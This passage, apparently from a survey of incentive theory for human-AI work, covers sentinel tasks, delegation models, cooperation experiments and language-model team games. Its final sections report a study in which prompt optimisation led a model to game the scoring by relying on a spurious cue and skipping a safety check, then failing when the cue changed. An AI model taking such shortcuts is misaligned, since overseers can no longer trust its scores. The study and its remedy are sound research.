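Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is linear in the number of correct answers and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't reduce this expected pay, because if Rosa marks only a tenth of the labels, she has to pay ten times as much for each correct one she marks.

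The paper gives a weaker bound for accuracy-based pay of any shape. If the worker is risk-neutral, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the error rate. Each tenfold fall in p therefore raises the lower bound on pay by a fixed amount instead of multiplying it by ten. The paper concludes that no scheme based only on accuracy can sustain effort at a bounded cost.

The proof, however, requires one pay rule to sustain the effort at every error rate. If Rosa knows p, she can pay less by designing the rule for it. At an error rate of 1%, she could give Tomas batches of 100 photographs and pay about 82 for each batch with no mistakes and nothing for the others. His best effort is again 0.5, and the expected pay is about 0.50 per label, a hundredth of the cost under the linear reward. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, batches of 1,000 keep the cost per label about the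 same.

This works because a single missed error costs Tomas the pay for the whole batch. But Rosa has to mark every label, and even when Tomas works as she intended, he earns nothing for about four batches in ten. If she cannot enlarge the batches as the AI improves, the pay per label again rises in proportion to 1/p.

### Planting errors and paying for catches

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant known errors, which they call sentinel tasks. With probability ρ, Rosa shows Tomas a label that she knows is wrong, and she pays a bonus b if he corrects it. He cannot tell which labels she has planted. If μ(b) is the utility he gets from the bonus, his effort satisfies

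ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e).

The formula no longer includes the AI's error rate. In the simplest version with a risk-neutral worker, effort is e = ρb. If Rosa plants errors in a tenth of the tasks and pays Tomas 5 for each one he catches, his effort is 0.5 however good the AI is. The bonuses cost her 0.25 per task on average.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to separating the reward for effort from the AI's natural error rate, but much of the saving comes from Rosa no longer paying for answers that the AI got right. Suppose she planted nothing, checked every label herself and paid 50 for each natural error that Tomas corrected. At an error rate of 1%, he would again choose 0.5 and she would again spend 0.25 per label. The bounds don't cover this scheme because the pay depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether Tomas was right. Compared with this scheme, planting allows smaller, more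 frequent bonuses and much less checking, since Rosa already knows the answers to the planted tasks.

Yin and colleagues state that their scheme always produces some effort, but this holds only if the first bit of effort costs little enough. If effort costs Tomas a flat 0.6 per unit, a one-in-ten chance of a bonus of 5 is worth only 0.5 per unit, so he does nothing. Rosa would have to offer a bonus of more than 6 to get any effort from him.

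Planted tasks also use up working time without producing a new label. If Rosa pays a fixed fee of 1 per task, the bonus is 5 and planting has no other cost, then by the paper's formula she should plant errors in 16% of tasks, which leads to an effort of 0.82. If the planting rate is fixed instead, she should set the bonus so that she spends as much on bonuses as on fees.

If Rosa can choose both the rate and the bonus, then under the same formulas she always gains by planting errors less often and paying a larger bonus. For a given effort, a risk-neutral worker's expected bonus is the same at any planting rate, and a lower rate wastes fewer tasks. In practice, a limit on the bonus or the worker's dislike of risk would have to determine the rate.

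Planting works only if workers cannot recognise the planted errors. If Tomas could always spot them, he would correct those and copy everything else. If he thinks an ordinary-looking task has an 8% chance of being planted instead of 10%, his effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes or altering its correct answers. Past mistakes look natural but are in limited supply. Altering correct answers is easier on a large scale but may produce unnatural errors. When the answer is a number, a small alteration may pass as acceptable and a large one may be obvious.

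### Tests with simulated workers

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real data with simulated workers. They spent a fixed budget on labels and combined the labels with AI predictions to estimate a statistic. They compared the scheme with three existing methods, each of which paid enough to produce an effort of 0.8, and corrected all three for the remaining errors.

The first test used Pew Research Center survey data to estimate the share of Americans who approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. The scheme needed about 80% less money than the other methods to reach the same precision. The second test concerned the link between a chemical modification of proteins and regions without a fixed structure, and the scheme saved about 70%.

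The scheme still gave more precise estimates than the others when simulated workers put the chance of a planted error at 80% of its true value. It also did when their effort was between 25% and 75% of what the researchers had predicted.

The savings may be overstated. The budget in the paper's printed algorithm includes the fixed fee and the cost of planting errors but not the bonuses, which are as large as the fee under the paper's formula. If the simulations also left out the bonuses and planting errors cost little, the true savings would be nearer 60% and 40%. The simulated workers are also programmed to follow a version of the effort formula, so the tests show how much the scheme could save if people respond to bonuses that way, but not whether they do.

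### Why an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI

A firm that pays no bonuses may also want a weaker AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must choose a project. A human and an AI each investigate which projects are good. The human finds out with probability e, which is also their level of effort, and the AI finds out with probability E at no cost. The human works only to influence the choice, because they and the organisation prefer different projects.

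Suppose the organisation gets 1 from its favourite project and 0.8 from the human's favourite, while the human gets 1 from their favourite and 0.5 from the organisation's. If neither investigation succeeds, both get nothing. Effort e reduces the human's payoff by e²/2. When the AI has the final say, the human's findings matter only if the AI has found nothing, so the human chooses e = 1 − E. When the human has the final say, they can also use their findings to overrule the AI, so they choose e = 1 − 0.5E.

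| AI's chance of success (E) | Human's effort, human decides | Organisation's payoff | Human's effort, AI decides | Organisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The organisation is better off with no AI than with one that succeeds 40% of the time, whether the human or the AI has the final say. An AI is worth using only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, in which case the AI should decide. Athey and colleagues say the human is then tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Lu and Tomlin's related result that a machine that predicts demand may lead managers to put less effort into their own forecasts.

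With this cost function, the organisation wants either the best AI available or none. But if effort responds more sharply to the AI's quality, the organisation can prefer a deliberately weakened AI. Suppose effort costs the human a flat 0.12 per unit and the AI makes the final decision. At E = 0.9, effort is worth 0.10 per unit to the human, which is less than it costs, so the human makes no effort and the organisation gets 0.90. At E = 0.87, effort is worth 0.13 per unit, so the human makes full effort and the organisation gets 0.97.

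Athey and colleagues call such a system "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which is biased towards projects that the human dislikes. A human who makes the final decision works harder to avoid relying on this AI's recommendation. This can benefit the organisation if the bias hurts the human much more than it hurts the organisation.

These results depend on effort being hidden, because an organisation that could observe effort could pay for it directly instead of weakening the AI. Limited liability is irrelevant, since the model has no wages or fines.

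### Jobs designed for low effort

The AI in Rosa's example makes careful work less useful. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), careful work remains just as useful, but AI makes careless work much easier, and the firm may respond by giving up on careful work altogether.

Suppose a successful report is worth 10 to a firm. A careful worker always succeeds, and a careless one succeeds half the time. Careful work costs the worker 4 in effort, and careless work costs 1.5. The firm can observe only whether the report succeeds, and it cannot impose fines. To get careful work, it must pay at least 5 for success, because carelessness saves the worker 2.5 in effort and halves the chance of being paid. A fixed wage of 1.5 is enough to get careless work if the worker has no better alternative.

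AI now lowers the cost of careful work to 3.75 and the cost of careless work to 0.5. The difference between them grows from 2.5 to 3.25, so the firm has to pay 6.5 for careful work.

| | Average pay | Firm's profit | Worker's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, careful work | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| No AI, careless work | 1.50 | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| AI, careful work | 6.50 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
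| AI, careless work | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |

When AI becomes available, the firm switches from careful to careless work, and both the firm and the worker end up worse off, even though AI makes each kind of work easier. Fahn and colleagues call the job with careful work a good job and the one with careless work a bad job. The bad job has narrower duties and requires less judgment.

The firm would rather the worker not use AI, but it may not be able to prevent it. At the original wage of 5, a worker who secretly used AI and worked carelessly would earn a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and the firm's profit would fall to 2.5. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at over 90% of the firms used personal AI tools for work.

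Workers with good alternatives are less at risk. If the worker could get a payoff of 2 elsewhere, even careless work would require a wage of 2.5, and the firm would keep the careful job after AI arrives. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that unemployment benefits can help preserve good jobs. In an extension with job search, they show that the shift to bad jobs can reinforce itself. When careful jobs become less profitable, firms offer fewer vacancies, which worsens workers' alternatives and makes bad jobs even cheaper.

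The result depends on AI helping careless work more than careful work. If AI lowered both costs by 1, the firm would still pay 5 for careful work and keep the good job, and the worker's payoff would rise from 1 to 2. Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on studies of writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker workers most. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar rise in the cost of incentives without this assumption. In its model, a better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed when the worker shirks.

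Fahn and colleagues' result also needs both hidden effort and limited liability. If the firm could observe effort, it would pay exactly the cost of careful work, and AI would raise its profit from 6 to 6.25. Without limited liability, the firm could earn the same profit even if effort were hidden, by paying 3.75 for success and fining the worker slightly more than 2.75 for failure. A careful worker never fails, so the firm would never collect the fine.

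## What people and language models do in these games

Theory often allows several equilibria, as when either Gita or Hugo could call the landlord about the broken light. Experiments can show what people do.

### Whether the cheapest member volunteers

In an experiment at Loyola Marymount University, 144 undergraduates played 24 rounds of a game in which everyone in a group received $1 if at least one member volunteered and nothing otherwise. Volunteering cost a member either 20 or 60 cents. The experimenters drew new costs and formed new groups every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

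The table shows the results for pairs who knew each other's costs. The last column assumes that the two members chose independently.

| Costs in the pair | Share who volunteered | Mixed equilibrium | Chance of exactly one volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20 cents | 51% | 80% | 50% |
| Both 60 cents | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| One 20 cents, one 60 cents | 92% (cheap), 16% (expensive) | 40% (cheap), 80% (expensive) | 79% |

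When the two members have unequal costs of volunteering, the mixed equilibrium wrongly predicts that the one with the higher cost will volunteer more often. People mostly settled on the member with the lower cost, as the theories of Schelling and of Harsanyi and Selten predict. At the observed rates, the higher-cost member would volunteer alone in about 1% of rounds. Unequal costs also made coordination easier, because they gave the pair an obvious candidate.

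Pairs in which both members had a low cost of volunteering did surprisingly badly. If your partner volunteers 51% of the time, you earn 51 cents on average by holding back and 80 cents by volunteering. Many people therefore held back even though volunteering would have earned them more on average.

In groups of six where three members had a low cost of volunteering and three had a high cost, 53% of the low-cost members and 7% of the high-cost members volunteered. This is close to an equilibrium in which only the low-cost members randomise, each volunteering 55% of the time.

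In other sessions, the experimenters hid the other members' costs, so people no longer knew who the obvious volunteer was. The overall rate of volunteering rose from 37.5% to 46.5%, but the share of rounds without a volunteer also rose, from 18.5% to 21% in pairs and from 14% to about 19% in groups of six.

Everyone in this experiment valued success equally, so the member with the lowest cost also had the lowest ratio of cost to benefit. *Not efficient but payoff dominant* (Bolle and Spiller, 2016) separated the two by giving members of four-person groups different costs and benefits, but setting each member's cost at 40% of their benefit. Members with low costs contributed about as often as those with high costs, although the group would have saved money by leaving the job to the member with the lowest cost. It seems that people decide by comparing their own cost with their own benefit,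 so the member with the lowest cost is the most likely to volunteer only when they also have the lowest ratio of cost to benefit.

Sheremeta's experiment with competing groups supports the same conclusion. When only the highest effort in each group counted, the strong players made most of the effort and the weak ones made little.

People also learn from whether their last contribution mattered. Bolle and Spiller's participants were more likely to contribute after a round in which their contribution would have been decisive, even though they then had new partners. In the Loyola Marymount experiment, people who got the dollar without volunteering were about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the next round.

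The lowest cost in that experiment was a fifth of the benefit, while Gita's was a hundredth. The theory is most fragile when the cost is close to zero, so the results are little evidence about a member who can help for free.

### When everyone has to contribute

Bolle and Spiller also varied how many contributors a group needed. When it needed all four, there were two equilibria in which nobody randomised, one where everyone contributes and one where no one does. A player gains by contributing only if the chance that all three others contribute is above 40%, so each of them must be at least 74% likely to do so.

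Between 74% and 93% of participants contributed. This fits fairly well with models that assume the largest equilibrium, such as Taitler and Ben-Porat's. But if people choose independently, all four members of a group would contribute only 30% of the time at the 74% rate and 75% of the time at the 93% rate, so a group could often miss the best equilibrium even when aiming for it.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Bolle and Spiller cite some in which people drifted towards the safer but worse equilibrium, and one by Feltovich and colleagues in which only 37% to 45% of people contributed when they could not communicate.

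### Giving to a common fund

Neutrality predicts that a grant paid for by taxing the contributors will crowd out their own giving one for one. Andreoni tested this by giving two sets of participants equivalent games, one with such a tax and one without. Giving fell by only about 71% of the tax. Because the experimenter set the monetary payoffs, the 29% shortfall must come from something other than money, such as mistakes or a warm glow from giving.

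How contributions turn into benefits can also affect who gives and whether the group succeeds. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang studied this in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026), with more than 1,600 people in 16 versions of a game. In ten of the versions, two players played at least 20 rounds together and shared 48 points each round, either 24 each or 36 and 12.

In the linear versions, the experimenters multiplied each contribution by a number between 1.3 and 1.9 and split the total equally between the two players. A player got back only 0.65 to 0.95 points for each point contributed, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to contribute nothing. Yet pairs contributed about 70% of their points in three of the five versions, and about 55% in the version with the lowest contributions.

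Repetition explains much of this. Players tended to give more after their partner had given more, and Wang and colleagues found that a model in which players care about fairness but don't reciprocate in this way could not account for the contributions. If the relationship is long enough, a player can give up 5 to 35 cents per euro now to keep a partner cooperating later.

That only works if both players gain from cooperating. When the richer player also had the higher multiplier, each player ended with 42 points if both contributed everything. When the richer player had the lower multiplier, each ended with 34.8, less than the 36 that the richer player could keep by contributing nothing. Both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds in the first case and 18.3% in the second.

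In the threshold versions, each player received 20 points if the total, after multiplication, reached a target, and nothing otherwise. Unequal endowments lowered the success rate regardless of which player was more productive. Players could reach the target in many ways, and those with different endowments could easily disagree about which way was fair. Pairs missed the target most often in the early rounds.

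One of these versions contains an exact tie. In it, the richer player had 36 points and a multiplier of 3, the poorer player had 12 points and a multiplier of 1, and the target was 60.

| Contributions (richer, poorer) | Richer player's payoff | Poorer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 36 | 12 |
| 18, 6 | 38 | 26 |
| 20, 0 | 36 | 32 |

If the poorer player gives nothing, the richer one can pay 20 points to earn 20, so is indifferent between contributing and not. That choice changes the other player's earnings by 20 points. Most commonly, each player gave half, but in a substantial share of groups only the richer player contributed. The players met repeatedly, so these results don't cleanly show how people break ties, but they are evidence against assuming that an indifferent member will do nothing.

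In groups of four, giving the higher multipliers to the players with larger endowments again produced the largest gain in the linear game but lowered the success rate in the threshold game.

### People working with an AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an early and much-quoted experiment on AI and effort. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability, for which he had real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one that they knew was perfect, good or less good.

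He tested the prediction behind the contracting paradox, that a better AI leads people to do less. Recruiters with the worse AI did spend more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. They were also more accurate than recruiters with the good AI, and the difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

The finding on effort is easier to accept than the one on accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the accuracy rates from the paper's regression results:

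| AI support | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Less good | 75% | 75.4% |
| Good | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with an AI differ by one percentage point, while the good AI outperforms the people using it by more than ten. Recruiters with the good AI would have done much better by copying every answer, so if anything they relied on it too little, as Collins points out. This does not fit the models of checking, in which effort can only improve on the AI's answer. Dell'Acqua himself assumes in his theory that a person who makes the effort always decides correctly.

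Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did.

In a more recent experiment, Agarwal and colleagues paid people online to judge whether statements were true, using predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but the loss of information was small, and showing them the AI's full prediction was still better than hiding part of it.

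Their larger problem was that they trusted their own judgment too much. When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction were less accurate than the AI was by itself. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining the AI's prediction badly with their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would barely beat letting the AI decide everything, so how hard people worked would hardly affect accuracy.

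When a bonus rewards independent work, it is hard to tell who earned it, because an honest worker will often reach the same answer as a good AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) looked for participants who chose to solve a problem themselves, which could earn them a bonus, and then submitted the AI's answer. The study treats this as a form of gaming, but a match alone doesn't prove that someone made no effort.

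### Language models that can pay to help a partner

Language models can also play the team members. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game on Holmström's model of teams. Each of two agents must pick one of several options with visible values, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a query cost k and give up the chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents pick their most valuable safe option.

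In the first test, a script played the partner. If the agent paid, the team was certain to succeed, and if it did not, the team was certain to fail. Success was worth 1 to the two agents together, and the agent's stake was the fraction of this that it received. Paying cost k plus the lost 0.35, so the agent was indifferent at a stake of

α = 0.35 + k.

At a query cost of 0.10, for example, paying was worthwhile for the individual only if the stake was above 0.45. Paying was always worthwhile for the team, since k was never more than 0.40.

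Malenfant ran 3,015 such decisions for each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The table shows how often each model paid. "Just below" and "just above" mean a stake 0.05 away from the indifference point. The first three columns cover 405 decisions each.

| Model | Just below | At indifference | Just above | All cases where paying was privately worse |
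|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the self-interested member in the theory. Nemotron paid in 0 of 405 decisions when paying lowered its own payoff, 11 of 405 when the two choices tied, and 404 of 405 when paying raised its payoff. The two models differed only at the tie, where the theory allows either choice. Sol usually paid there and Nemotron almost never did, so a prediction of zero effort that depends on indifference would have been right for Nemotron and wrong for Sol.

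Fable paid almost every time, whatever its stake. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misread them. In one case it noted that not paying would earn 0.05 more, but refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". An agent that can calculate exactly what it would gain by free-riding therefore does not always free-ride.

Unlike the others, Opus rarely paid when it would lose 0.05 by doing so, but paid in about 59% of the cases where the loss was larger. In its short written explanations for those cases, it often put the partner's safety first. Such explanations may not show what produced the choice, and generosity here involves no real sacrifice because only the model's score falls.

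### Without a scripted partner

The script removes the hardest part of a team game, guessing what the other member will do. Malenfant also ran the full game, in which both agents had to find the fact, pass it on and use it. With equal stakes and a query cost of 0.10, each agent gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10. Both agents querying is a strict equilibrium, and so is neither querying. Querying is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 90% likely to query too.

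| Model | Paid | Team succeeded | Followed the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4% | 20.0% | 68.9% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Random valid choices | 55.8% | 11.7% | 100% |

The models' order almost reversed from the scripted test. Sol, which never paid at a private loss in that test, now always paid, and Fable paid about a quarter of the time. Fable may have paid less often than before because paying no longer guaranteed the partner's safety, or because the scripted test had spelled out the consequences of each choice. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and part of Fable's poor result comes from replies in the wrong format.

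Once the cost k is above 0.15, paying is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by stopping. But until k reaches 0.30, both agents still do better if both pay than if neither does. Sol paid 70% of the time at 0.30 and only 4.4% at 0.40, which is more consistent with choosing for the whole team than with giving a best reply to a partner. The scripted test had displayed each action's private payoff and instructed the model to maximise it, so Sol's apparent selfishness there may have come from following that instruction.

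Larger groups make the 90% condition much harder to meet. With ten agents, each of the other nine would have to be about 98.8% likely to pay. Sol still paid 96% of the time, and its teams succeeded in 69% of episodes. Opus paid 90% of the time in pairs but 15% in groups of ten, which is closer to what the theory suggests.

Malenfant cites work by Kirshner, Pan and Wu in which language models also acted as principals. The models tended to choose enforceable incentive contracts over ones based on trust, and their behaviour moved closer to equilibrium when they deliberated more.

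### A learned cue as a substitute for effort

In the standard version of the game, the option with the highest visible value is always the unsafe one. Malenfant designed it this way on purpose and didn't tell the agents. He then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores and rewrites its instructions to score better.

With its new instructions, Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it exerted effort fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had learned to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next one. This cue substituted for effort, so effort added nothing. The change was an improvement under the game's scoring, because an agent that relies on the cue can also do its own task and earn up to 1, compared with 0.55 if both agents exert effort.

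Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the cue.

| Which option is unsafe | Muse's success with the new instructions | Muse's success with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most valuable | 100% | 22.2% |
| Unrelated to value | 12.5% | 89.1% |
| Always the least valuable | 0% | 100% |

The change made the game easier, because the option that looked best was now usually or always safe. Muse failed because it kept avoiding that option and no longer paid to check. This failure was not predictable from its earlier success rate, because a team scored 100% whether it found the facts or relied on a pattern that happened to hold.

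Optimisation did not always remove the effort. With two of the three sets of instructions that GEPA produced for Opus, the model relied on the cue and failed in the same way. With the third, it made the effort every time and kept succeeding after both changes.

Malenfant's own remedy, CREDIT, trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so a model can't solve them all by relying on a visible cue. It rewards a query only if querying leads to a better result than not querying. After this training, Muse queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game. But it also queried when it didn't need to. In the version where the least valuable option was unsafe, the query improved on the best alternative only 7.3% of the time.
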